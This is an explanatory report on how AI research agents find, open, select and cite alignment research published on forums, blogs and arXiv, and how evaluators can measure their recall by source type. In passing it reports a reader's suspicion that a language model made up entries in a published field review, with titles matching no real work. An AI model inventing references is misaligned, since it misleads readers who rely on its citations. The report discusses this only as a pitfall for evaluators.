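# How AI research agents treat blog posts, forum posts and preprints in AI alignment research

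## Where alignment research is published and how an AI agent reaches it

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. It ranges from mathematical theory about what it means for a system to have a goal to experiments on language models already in use.

Much alignment research never appears in a journal. Researchers post it on discussion forums, their own websites and the websites of AI companies, or upload it to arXiv, an open archive where scientists deposit papers without waiting for peer review. Readers who want an overview of this work can now use a research agent, a language model that takes many steps to search, read pages and write a cited report. If the agent misses the forum posts, or finds them and leaves them out, readers can't easily tell from the report.

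### Forums, blogs, laboratories, arXiv and conferences

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and AI where anyone can open an account. The Alignment Forum is its smaller companion for alignment research. Only approved members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. A text that appears at more than one address is called a crosspost. On both sites, no referee has to accept a post's argument before it is published. Readers vote and comment afterward, sometimes with long technical objections.

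Some researchers publish on their own sites, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does with his long essays. Organisations also have blogs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs an Alignment Science Blog, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, runs one too. Redwood Research's *Sitemap* (2025) lists a post measuring the mathematics that models can do without writing out their reasoning and, a few lines later, one titled "Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?" Experiments and commentary appear at the same web address, so an agent can infer little from the address about which it has found.

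A paper on arXiv is a preprint, made public before or without peer review. arXiv's moderators check that a submission belongs in its subject category but do not referee it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes rapid uploading to arXiv without peer review as widespread and as one of the obstacles to sampling the field fairly. Peer-reviewed alignment papers mostly appear at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors usually put a copy of a conference paper on arXiv as well, so a paper found there may or may not have been peer reviewed.

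Blog posts, forum posts and laboratory reports make up the field's grey literature, which is research published outside journals and conferences. Alignment papers openly rely on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a preprint about handing alignment research over to AI systems, cites arXiv papers alongside posts from Anthropic's and Redwood's blogs, a short note from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, an essay from Carlsmith's site and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. An agent limited to arXiv could not have found all of these sources.

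### How much appears where

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues tried to gather the field's literature into one dataset and describe it in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They focused their analysis on the Alignment Forum and arXiv, the two largest sources that did not merely repeat material from elsewhere. Publication on the Forum grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022. Most contributors had written little, but six researchers had each published more than 60 articles on the Forum or arXiv.

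The team's first count of alignment papers on arXiv was too low. They had started from a bibliography of early 2020 and added to it by hand, cautiously, to keep irrelevant papers out. Their first graph showed the number of papers declining in recent years. They doubted this, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment articles from the other articles that alignment researchers cite. They ran it over arXiv's whole artificial-intelligence category and kept everything that scored above 75%. The decline had appeared only because the old lists stopped, and with the papers the classifier found added, the graph showed rapid growth.

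Kirchner and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the articles into five clusters by subject, based on numerical representations of the meaning of each title and abstract. After reading samples, they named the clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (systems such as language models that turn an input into an output), AI governance and value alignment. The foundations cluster, the most theoretical, held most of the field's seminal work. Its articles appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum, and relatively few people wrote most of them. The cluster had weak connections to the more applied work on agent and tool alignment.

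If most theory still appears on the Alignment Forum, an agent that neglects the Forum will mostly miss theory, and its report will look complete to someone who knows only the experimental side. However, Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that Forum posts and arXiv papers differ in format and that these differences bias the numerical representation. Some of the apparent split between theory and application could therefore come from differences in how abstracts are written. The count also stops in 2022, before the large expansion of research on language models.

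The *Methodology* page of the 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, an annual survey of the field, describes a search of arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, the papers of about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts under the "AI" tag. The reviewers gathered about 3,300 candidate links and kept 700 to 800, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. They attribute the rise partly to looking harder. They give no breakdown by type of publication. They report that automated scraping missed a good deal and that filtering with a language model left systematic gaps, so they went through the filtered links by hand.

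Other surveys choose the source type in advance. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research, so it excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it calls them "central platforms" for certain communities. It lists this exclusion as a limitation. A reader who took its sample for the whole field would conclude that the forums contribute nothing.

### Posts that came before papers

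When a post precedes a paper on the same idea, an agent that finds only the paper may misdate the idea and credit the wrong people. In January 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman posted a literature review on the Alignment Forum about goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, October 2024) cites that post for earlier researchers' conceptual and mathematical definitions, so anyone tracing the concept back from the paper has to go through the Forum. The paper's own definition compares how likely a given pattern of behaviour is under a procedure that generates near-optimal behaviour for some reward and under one that picks behaviour with less regard to any goal.

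In the second, more recent case, Carlsmith posted his essay "Can we safely automate alignment research?" on his website on 30 April 2025. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which appeared in May 2026, addresses the same problem and cites the essay.

These dates show the order of publication, not when the ideas originated. The 2021 post was a review, so the definitions in it are older, and people had discussed automating alignment research before Carlsmith wrote about it. But an agent that relies only on the papers to determine who raised each idea, and when, will give a date that is more than three years too late in one case and a year too late in the other.

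### One run of a research agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of research agents, divide a run into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. In the planning step the model turns the user's question into a plan P = [s₁, s₂, …, sₙ], a sequence of subgoals. For each subgoal sᵢ it then writes a set of search queries:

Qᵢ = M(P, sᵢ, E)

Here M is the language model and E is the evidence it has gathered so far. Early results shape later searches through E. If the first search returns only conference papers, the agent picks up their vocabulary, and its next queries will tend to find more conference papers.

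Suppose a user asks how researchers have defined goal-directedness in AI. The agent makes "early definitions" one of its subgoals and sends a query to a search tool. The tool searches its index of stored documents and returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of a sentence or two from the document. The 2021 Forum review might be fourth on the list. Opening a page takes time and uses up some of the limited text the model can process at once, so the agent picks only a few results based on these details, and a second tool fetches the text of those pages. The agent then chooses which of the works it has read to rely on, writes its answer and cites a source for each claim.

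The review can drop out at four points:

| Stage of loss | What happens to the 2021 review | Where an evaluator can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Not returned | It is missing from every result list | The log of queries and results |
| Not opened | It is on a list, but the agent never requests the page or the page fails to load | The log of page requests |
| Not selected | The agent reads it and uses other works instead | The opened pages, set against the report |
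| Not cited correctly | The report gives a wrong author, title or claim, or credits the 2024 paper | The citation, set against the page itself |

The agent may be unable to fix a loss at the first stage. Index coverage is the range of documents a search tool holds, and if it doesn't include a post, no rewording of the query will find it.

The stages also compound. For an agent that opens whatever it cites, the chance that a work ends up in the report with a correct citation is a product:

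P(returned) × P(opened, if returned) × P(selected, if opened) × P(cited correctly, if selected)

In a hypothetical example, a paper with a 95% chance of passing each of the four stages would pass them all about 81% of the time, while a forum post with an 80% chance at each stage would do so about 41% of the time. A moderate disadvantage at each stage would therefore make the post about half as likely as the paper to pass all four, and the finished report alone would not show which stage excluded it.

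Omissions can spread further when other agents depend on the search. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which four "librarian" agents compile a survey of earlier methods. Five other agents read the survey, then spend up to 48 hours trying to correct a fault in a language model's behaviour. All five therefore start without any method the librarians missed.

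People also make mistakes when they cite forum posts. The reference list of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a 2022 post to "Alignment Forum" rather than to the person who wrote it. An agent that copies the entry without opening the post will repeat the error.

### What "authoritative" can mean

A common explanation for missing posts is that agents favour authoritative sources. This could mean at least three habits, which predict different behaviour.

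An agent that judges authority by peer review would mark down an arXiv preprint, an Anthropic blog post and a LessWrong post alike, since referees have approved none of them.

It can also mean the standing of the institution behind a work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a comparison of corporate and academic output, counts research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI as research, but excludes system cards, product promotions and posts that duplicate papers. This rule depends heavily on who published a post, so an equally careful post by someone with no affiliation would not enter the sample. An agent that weighs sources this way would readily use an Anthropic post and pass over an independent researcher's blog, although neither has been through review.

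Or authority can mean that a site is popular and that many other pages link to it or cite it. By this third standard, LessWrong might do rather well because it is a large site with many links pointing to it, while a personal blog with the same essay would do badly. Popularity and review often don't go together. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) found many preprints in its search of the academic literature, some extensively cited, and warned that these may never have been rigorously reviewed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of nine AI search platforms, uses "citation preference" only for the distribution of websites that a platform cites, and cautions that repeated citation does not establish trustworthiness. It also examines whether the most-cited sites let newcomers publish with few barriers.

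Saying that an agent "favours authoritative sources" does not yet explain its choices. If an agent cites a laboratory post and ignores a forum post, that is evidence against a strict preference for peer review, but does not show whether the agent favours institutional standing or popularity.

An evaluator needs to know whether a work's place of publication lowers its chance of being used, apart from its relevance and quality. A source preference here means a tendency to select items from one site over equally suitable items from another. Counting the forum posts in finished reports cannot establish such a preference, because a low count could also mean that few posts were relevant to the question, that the search tool did not include them, or that they were worse than the papers the agent chose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) therefore compares pairs of items that meet the same requirements.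 It rotates the list so that each item appears once in every position, which prevents the effect of result order from being mistaken for a preference.

In alignment writing, quality is harder to hold equal across venues than relevance, because the usual signs of quality depend on the venue. Conferences have referees' decisions, forums have votes, and citation counts are higher for work that other authors find convenient to cite.

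## Listing what a complete search should find

To tell whether an agent missed a post, an evaluator needs a reference list of the works that a complete search on one question should find, compiled by people who have not seen the agent's output. The evaluator can then calculate recall for each source type, such as the share of listed forum posts or preprints that the agent finds and cites correctly.

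Researchers in medicine and ecology sometimes test database searches in this way. Nobody knows every relevant work, so true recall can't be measured. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends measuring "relative recall", the share of a set of relevant publications, chosen in advance, that the search finds. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues found such a check mentioned in only one of 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and one of 100 protocols from Cochrane, a network known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence.

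Lagisz and colleagues divide the number of benchmark works found by the number the database holds, because they want to judge the wording of a search and not the database's coverage. An evaluator of a research agent should divide by the number of works on the whole list instead. If a search tool's index holds 10 of 25 relevant forum posts and the agent cites all 10, the original calculation gives 100%, even though the report omits 15 relevant posts.

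### What academic reviews leave out

Copying a reference list from a published review of alignment research would be quickest, but the selection rules of these reviews tend to exclude posts before anyone has judged them.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* began with four seed papers, which the team picked using expert judgement and Google Scholar counts above 1,000 citations. All four are about training AI systems with human preferences. Through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, the team collected 576 papers on value alignment that cite the seeds, sorted them by citation count and kept 94. The team called citation counts a weak proxy for quality, but much-cited papers are a sensible sample for its purpose of describing the dominant view of values in the field. They make a poor reference list for a theoretical question, because a forum post that many alignment researchers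 have read can have very few formal citations, and someone writing a post on the theory of goals has no particular reason to cite a paper on human feedback.

Other reviews filter by venue. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, started with 34,213 publications dated between January 2019 and January 2024 and ended with 411. They took the initial pool from the archives of conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, excluding workshops. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced the pool to 2,136 papers, and the inclusion criteria removed most of those. They also added some closely related works from elsewhere, including arXiv, so preprints could be included. Their list of venues names no forum or blog, so the size of the pool doesn't show that the search covered posts.

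McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and accepted only final publications tagged as computer science, which excluded preprints as well as blog and forum posts. The search returned 734 papers.

A compiler can still take peer-reviewed works from these reviews. The posts and many of the preprints have to come from somewhere else.

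### Nominations, field reviews and citations

For the earlier question of how researchers have defined goal-directedness in AI, someone compiling the list could begin by asking several researchers, some theoretical and some experimental, which works an answer would be wrong to omit. The request should mention posts explicitly, since people asked for "the literature" may name only papers. Asking each person separately is better, because a group discussion will make their lists more alike.

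Riedel and Deibel, who released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI in 2020, emailed the organisations they covered to ask for missing papers. Almost all replied, but some may not have known about their own newest papers because the researchers had not yet reported them to management. Readers also nominated works in the comments on *TAI safety bibliographic database*, the copy of the announcement on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement). One of the compilers agreed there to add several papers, but expected to drop them at the next review as too concerned with near-term problems. A written inclusion rule, fixed before nominations arrive, would let a compiler decide on each one only once.

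A list of articles that a search should find can reveal specific faults in the search. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* listed 30 articles that its review team considered important. Web of Science returned 25 of them. The search terms missed two of the others, and the database did not hold the remaining three. Adding Scopus and Google Scholar raised the total to 29. Such lists can also include grey literature. *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow* reports that Google Scholar returned every item of grey literature on its list except one thesis. Searching for the thesis by title found it, but it was not among the first 300 results for the review's own query.

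The marine team revised its search terms until they retrieved the listed articles, so its 96.7% partly reflects how closely the search was fitted to those articles. An agent's score has the same problem if an evaluator rewrites the agent's instructions until it finds the listed posts. Evaluators can avoid this by holding back part of the list for a final test.

Field reviews that include posts are the next place to look. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises its links by research agenda. For goal-directedness, the obvious starting point is "agent foundations", an agenda that tries to formalise notions such as agency and optimisation strength. The reviewers list ten outputs under it. But the review covers December 2024 to November 2025, with a few exceptions. The Alignment Forum literature review of 2021 and Xu and Rivera's preprint of October 2024 are both earlier, so a compiler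 who relied on this edition alone could easily miss them.

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible" work, the kind one can already write a paper about. A survey can therefore process every Alignment Forum post and still favour the posts that look most like papers. The reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise, but *Methodology* still warns readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence that a work is irrelevant.

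Someone also has to open every entry before it goes on the list. A reader whose group's work appeared in the review commented that three entries had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post. A critique listed alongside them had a placeholder instead of a link. The reader suspected that a language model had made them up. If a compiler copied such a critique into a reference list, every agent would lose marks for not finding a work that does not exist.

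Citations lead to works that neither experts nor reviewers thought of. *Using citation tracking for systematic literature searching* describes the general procedure, which starts from known "seed references" and searches backward through the works they cite and forward through later works that cite them. Cochrane's standards make the backward search mandatory, according to *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews*. McKinlay and colleagues searched backward by inspecting 75 papers from the bibliographies of those they had already chosen. They added 44, about a quarter of the 172 papers they went on to code. They went back only one step to keep the work manageable.

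A backward search from Xu and Rivera's preprint would reach the 2021 Forum review. Searching forward from a post is harder, because academic indexes cover the forums poorly. To find critiques, the shallow reviewers used Google Scholar, LessWrong's backlinks (which show the posts that link to a given post) and Ahrefs (a commercial tool that tracks links between websites). They still thought their coverage of critiques was probably "severely lacking".

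The choice of seeds matters as much as the searching. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built from about 350 seed papers. Its compiler collected roughly 8,000 papers that cite at least three of them, then had Anthropic's Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The compiler warns that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv entry. An essay that discusses a well-known idea without citing any paper would not meet the three-citation rule. Compilers can reduce the problem by including posts among the seeds and following links in the text as well as formal references.

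### One work at several addresses

The compiler should merge crossposts into one record that holds every known address, and give full credit to an agent that cites any of those addresses. If the list counted the LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of the 2021 review as two works, an agent that cited one copy would score 50% even though it had found the whole text.

Software can suggest which records to merge, but simple rules miss some duplicates. Matching by identifier would leave two records for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, because its EA Forum and LessWrong copies have different identifiers. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* used approximate matching on title, authors, date and journal together, because small typographical differences were expected to make exact title matching fail often. For posts, the opening sentences could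 replace the journal. The raw list is worth keeping after merging, since the duplicates record where the copies are. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* discusses an alignment dataset whose compilers left duplicates in their public spreadsheet and removed them only when extracting the texts.

A preprint and the conference paper it became can share a record, but the record should keep both dates. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance, then replaced that date with the publication date once the paper came out in a journal or at a conference. They therefore counted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper by Levinstein and Soares available since at least 2017, as a 2020 work. If their list were used to test whether an agent credits ideas to the right year, the list's own date for this paper would be wrong.

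If a forum post later grew into a paper with new experiments, listing them as two linked records is better than combining them into one, because readers need the post to see who proposed the idea and the paper for the results.

Each record also needs separate labels for the source type, which is the kind of publication, and the host site, which is the website that holds a particular copy. The source type stays the same when someone posts another copy elsewhere.

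| Work | Host of the copy an agent cites | Source type |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper with a copy on arXiv | arXiv | Peer-reviewed paper |
| Paper available only on arXiv | arXiv | Preprint |
| Essay from a researcher's own site, crossposted | LessWrong | Personal blog post |
| Post from a company's research blog, crossposted | Alignment Forum | Laboratory post |
| Text written for the Alignment Forum | LessWrong | Forum post |

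An evaluator using a single label could not tell whether an agent avoids LessWrong specifically or informal writing in general. Reference software can also blur such distinctions. Riedel and Deibel's Zotero database filed all web content as a "blog post" for technical reasons, so that field cannot be used to distinguish a forum discussion from a laboratory's report.

### What two compilers both missed

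Two people who compile lists separately can estimate how many works both of them missed. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease two reporting systems both failed to record. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the formula:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

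Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of entries they share, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one compiler lists 40 works on goal-directedness and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second compiler has found half of the works on the first list. If that compiler also found half of all relevant works, the total is about 60. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives 41 × 31/21 − 1, or 59.5. Together the compilers have 50 different works, so they have probably missed about ten, with an approximate 95% interval from zero to about 20.

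The reasoning depends on the two compilers searching independently. If neither reads personal blogs and 15 relevant essays appear only there, those essays don't affect n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate stays at about 60, although the true total may be nearer 75.

Compilers who do find some posts can partly detect this problem by calculating the estimate separately for papers and posts. Suppose the lists of 40 and 30 contain 25 and 20 papers, with 16 in common, and 15 and 10 posts, with 4 in common. The formula gives about 31 papers, of which the compilers already have 29, and about 34 posts, of which they have only 21. Nearly all the missing works are posts, and the estimated total rises to about 65. The estimate for posts is very uncertain because the lists share only four, but the compilers can still use it to decide where to keep looking.

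The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues estimated the number of articles missing from two medical reviews. For one review, a model chosen by hand gave 82 missing articles and an automated procedure gave 127. For the other, the figures were 140 and 188. An estimate this unstable can justify another round of searching, but evaluators should still calculate recall from the number of works on the list, because nobody can check whether an agent found a work that nobody has identified.

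### Recall at each stage

In the following invented example, a reference list contains 25 forum posts and 25 preprints, and an evaluator uses the logs of one run to follow each work through the four stages. Each percentage is the share of works from the previous stage that get through.

| Stage | Forum posts | Share | Preprints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the reference list | 25 | | 25 | |
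| Returned by the search | 15 | 60% | 22 | 88% |
| Opened | 12 | 80% | 22 | 100% |
| Selected | 6 | 50% | 16 | 73% |
| Cited correctly | 4 | 67% | 15 | 94% |

Recall is 4 out of 25 (16%) for forum posts and 15 out of 25 (60%) for preprints. The number of works lost at each stage gives a misleading picture of how this gap arises. At selection the agent drops six posts and six preprints, but it had opened only 12 posts compared with 22 preprints, so it keeps half of the posts it opened and almost three-quarters of the preprints.

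The ratio of the forum posts' share to the preprints' share is 0.68 for being returned, 0.80 for being opened, 0.69 for being selected and 0.71 for being cited correctly. The product of these ratios is 0.27, which matches the overall ratio of 16% to 60%. Posts do worse at every stage, and no one stage explains most of the gap. A curated collection that improved only the search would leave the other three ratios unchanged.

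Twenty-five works of each type can settle very little. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed proportion p out of n works:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for recall is about 6–35% for forum posts and 41–77% for preprints. These ranges don't overlap, so the example supports a difference between the two types. The size of that difference is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 17 to 63 percentage points.

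The evidence is even weaker at individual stages because fewer works reach them. At selection, the intervals are 25–75% for forum posts and 52–87% for preprints. An agent that selected both types at the same rate could easily produce these results. From this run alone, an evaluator could report that posts had lower recall, but could not say with any confidence that the agent was less likely to select posts than preprints after reading them.

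With 100 works of each type and the same recall, the intervals would narrow to about 10–24% and 50–69%. Few alignment questions have 100 relevant forum posts, so a larger test will usually need to combine several questions, each with its own reference list. These intervals are probably still too narrow, because the formula treats each work as an independent trial. One badly worded query can miss five posts at once, and a different query on the next run might find them all. Evaluators should run the agent several times on each question and base the uncertainty on how much recall varies between questions, rather than on the total number of works.

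## Checking whether the search returns the work and the agent can open it

In the invented example, ten of the 25 forum posts never appeared in a result list, so the agent can't have considered and rejected them. Either its search tool did not include them, or its queries returned other pages instead. Three more posts appeared in the results, but the agent did not open them. A page that fails to load will be missing from the finished report, just like a page the agent ignored. An evaluator has to rule out these causes before attributing the missing posts to the agent's preferences.

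### What the academic indexes hold

Research agents built for academics mostly search a database of scholarly works instead of the open web. Several rely on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 320 million works. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* defines a work as any scholarly document, such as an article, dataset, dissertation or preprint. OpenAlex's *Work Types Overview* lists 25 types. They include "preprint" and "report", which is for technical reports that an institution or company issues outside the journal system, but there is no type for blog or forum posts.

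A kind of work without its own type can still be in OpenAlex, because a catch-all type covers unusual items such as news. The sources of the records are better evidence of whether forum posts are included. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, the records come from DOI registration agencies (DOIs are permanent identifiers for publications), from arXiv, Zenodo and thousands of institutional repositories, and from publishers. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are not among the sources it lists, and a forum post normally has no DOI. A post could still be included if its author deposited a copy in a repository.

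OpenAlex extracts each work's references and matches them to other works in its catalogue. When an arXiv paper cites a forum post that isn't in the catalogue, the citation isn't counted, and an agent that follows citations to find important work will miss the post again.

A smaller problem with preprints is that an evaluator who filters OpenAlex by the type "preprint" may miss papers that began on arXiv and later appeared at a conference. OpenAlex merges the arXiv copy and the published version of a paper into one work, and it uses "preprint" only for articles whose primary location is a preprint repository.

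Semantic Scholar takes records from more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and its own web crawler. The crawler could pick up a paper from a researcher's own site, but nothing in the list of sources suggests that Semantic Scholar covers forums systematically.

Google Scholar's main test is whether a website consists primarily of scholarly articles. These can include technical reports, drafts and preprints, but not news, magazine articles or editorials. LessWrong hosts a great deal besides research, so it probably fails the test even if a particular post reads like a technical report. A personal site made up mostly of papers has a better chance of passing. The test may explain why Google Scholar could return nearly all the grey literature on one ecology team's list, since theses and technical reports fit its rules, and still be a poor place to look for alignment posts.

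Elicit, a research tool that searches academic papers and writes reports on them, has the same limits because it draws its roughly 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed. It includes arXiv preprints but states that it leaves out non-academic publications. It also cites a 2025 study in which OpenAlex held 98.6% of 1,249 papers from international clinical guidelines. That figure is reassuring for a medical review but has no bearing on alignment posts. Elicit updates the papers behind its reports weekly, which alone can keep a new preprint out for a few days.

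Undermind, a similar tool, searches the Semantic Scholar collection first and can add a quick web search in its chat window, according to Tay's *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*. Tay, a librarian, prefers such tools to general research agents because they almost never invent references. He describes one way they might avoid it: the database gives each passage an identifier, the model cites the identifier, and ordinary software rejects any identifier that isn't in the database. This method depends on a closed collection, which also excludes forum posts.

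An Elicit report without a single LessWrong post is therefore no evidence of a preference, because the posts were never candidates.

### Moving posts to arXiv

All these indexes hold arXiv preprints, so authors could try to make their posts findable by uploading them to arXiv. This no longer works for some posts, because arXiv announced on 31 October 2025 that its computer-science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof, and workshop review generally doesn't count. arXiv said that language models had made such papers quick to write and that its moderators were receiving too many.

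If the 2021 Forum review of goal-directedness were submitted to arXiv's computer-science section today, a journal or conference would probably have to accept it first. The same would apply to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, because it argues for a position. The rule doesn't cover posts that report a new experiment or prove a theorem, although moderators still decide whether to accept them. It therefore mostly affects conceptual essays and surveys, which the forums publish freely. An author planning to move a post would do well to check arXiv's current wording, because this announcement covered only one section and arXiv may have revised it.

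Zenodo, a general research repository, accepts deposits without peer review and gives them DOIs. OpenAlex collects records from Zenodo, but Elicit updates its reports from Semantic Scholar and PubMed, so a Zenodo deposit might appear in OpenAlex but not in Elicit.

### What general web search returns

General research agents search the open web, which doesn't exclude posts for not being scholarly. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations between 613 people and ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Participants requested copies of their data, as European law entitles them to do, and donated them to the study. The researchers could see the search queries, the URLs returned and the URLs cited in the answer when a platform's export included them. ChatGPT accounts for 84% of the conversations. Claude accounts for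 9,267, and it searched the web in only 1,696 of its replies. These were everyday chatbot conversations, not long research runs.

Amani and colleagues also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so an evaluator should first confirm that an agent searched at all. On the prompts for which all four models searched, GPT-5.3-chat received about 37 URLs per prompt and DeepSeek's model about 18, so a relevant post had roughly twice as many places to appear in GPT-5.3-chat's results.

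The search engines behind the four platforms also returned different sites. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's ten most frequent sites supplied 21.3% of its results, and Grok's top ten supplied 32.3%. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists and ranked highly for DeepSeek. Amani and colleagues describe both sites as completely absent from Claude's results, but an appendix to the same paper describes Reddit as prominent on all four platforms. The main text compares only the top-ten lists, so Reddit may have ranked below Claude's top ten, and the paper doesn't show that Claude's search never returns it.

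Even if Reddit's absence were confirmed, it would not show that Claude avoids forums. The same appendix puts GitHub and Stack Overflow near the top of Claude's results, and Stack Overflow's questions and answers are written by its users. The model also chooses only from what the search engine returns, and Reddit could be missing there because it blocks one company's crawler or licenses its content to another.

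Most pages that a search returns go uncited, whatever their type. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the addresses its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. It is therefore normal for a forum post to appear in the results but not in the answer. An uncited post may still have influenced the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support in a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite, though some of these facts could have come from the model's memory. About 5% of the addresses ChatGPT cited were not in its search results, and Amani and colleagues attribute these to the model's memory. An agent can therefore occasionally cite a well-known post that its search missed.

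Amani and colleagues conclude that agents prefer to cite more "authoritative" sites, because the cited pages came from more popular sites than the returned pages did. They measure authority by a site's position in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. A Reddit comment therefore counts as highly authoritative, because Reddit is one of the most visited sites in the world, and a preprint gets arXiv's rank whatever its quality. The finding is about popularity and doesn't support the idea that agents favour peer review. It also doesn't account for relevance or position in the result list, which controlled tests of source labels try to do.

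Earlier figures also suggest that AI search systems don't generally avoid user-written pages. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations that models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google produced between March and May 2025. Social media received 10.0% of them, academic sites (including arXiv) 1.7% and community blogs 1.3%. The low academic share is unsurprising because the users' questions ranged from share prices to song lyrics. The figure for blogs is probably too low, because Yang looked for blogs only among the 200 most-cited sites. Citations to small personal blogs would be among the 60.1% left unclassified.

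An audit from December 2025 appears to contradict the finding about popularity. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The queries were trending US search terms, questions related to those terms and controversial questions from Quora. The researchers concluded that every AI engine except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than Google and Bing returned. In the table below, a higher Tranco rank number means a less popular site.

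| Search engine | Mean Tranco rank | Median Tranco rank |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 41,428 | 746 |
| Bing | 48,125 | 2,412 |
| ChatGPT | 40,442 | 713 |
| Grok | 42,847 | 2,507 |
| Google AI Mode | 43,119 | 1,809 |
| Perplexity | 48,208 | 1,362 |
| Gemini | 64,121 | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 69,054 | 3,912 |

These figures support a narrower conclusion. Five of the six AI engines cited less popular sites than Google returned, but only Gemini and Copilot were clearly below Bing as well. AI Mode falls between the two traditional engines on both measures. (Several of the differences that Zhang and colleagues print beside the means do not follow from them, so the means and medians are safer to use.)

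The two studies can both be right because Amani and colleagues compared an agent's citations with its own search results, while Zhang and colleagues compared citations with Google's results. Suppose an agent's search returns pages with a median popularity rank of 5,000 (lower is more popular), the agent cites pages with a median of 3,000, and Google's first page for the same question has a median of 750. The agent has chosen the more popular pages from its own results, as Amani and colleagues found, but its citations are still less popular than Google's results. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the citations, so they can't tell whether the search or the model brought in the less popular sites.

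Their audit is mildly encouraging for specialist sites, since 37% of the domains it recorded appeared only in the AI engines' citations. But when an AI engine cited a site that Google or Bing had also returned, that site was most often the first result. An evaluator can't predict from either study how often LessWrong will appear for a question about goal-directedness, and so has to test that directly.

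### Whether the page opens

A site can use a public file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch. AI companies often run separate crawlers to gather training data, build a search index and fetch pages that users want, and the file can allow one and disallow another. An evaluator should read this file for every site on the reference list and look for rules about the crawlers that the agent's tools use. A rule against a training crawler does not explain a missing search result. The file is only a request, but some sites also block visitors at the server or make them prove they are human. The evaluator can find this out only by trying to fetch the page.

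Pages that depend on JavaScript can fail less visibly. The server may send a nearly empty document with a program that fills in the text in the browser, so a page tool that doesn't run the program gets almost none of the text. One stored copy of an Alignment Forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, contains 251 characters, including the title and a notice that the site requires JavaScript, but none of the argument. A stored copy of another Alignment Forum post contains the full text. Two copies are too few to show how often this happens, and the difference could come from the tools that fetched them rather than from the posts.

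An agent's log may record the empty page as a success. Amani and colleagues counted a cited address as valid if the server answered with a success code, and 86% of the addresses ChatGPT cited from its search results passed. They could not classify another 10%, for reasons such as timeouts and bot blocking. A page that holds only a JavaScript notice will usually return a success code, so this check would count it as valid. To catch such pages, evaluators need to look at the text the agent received.

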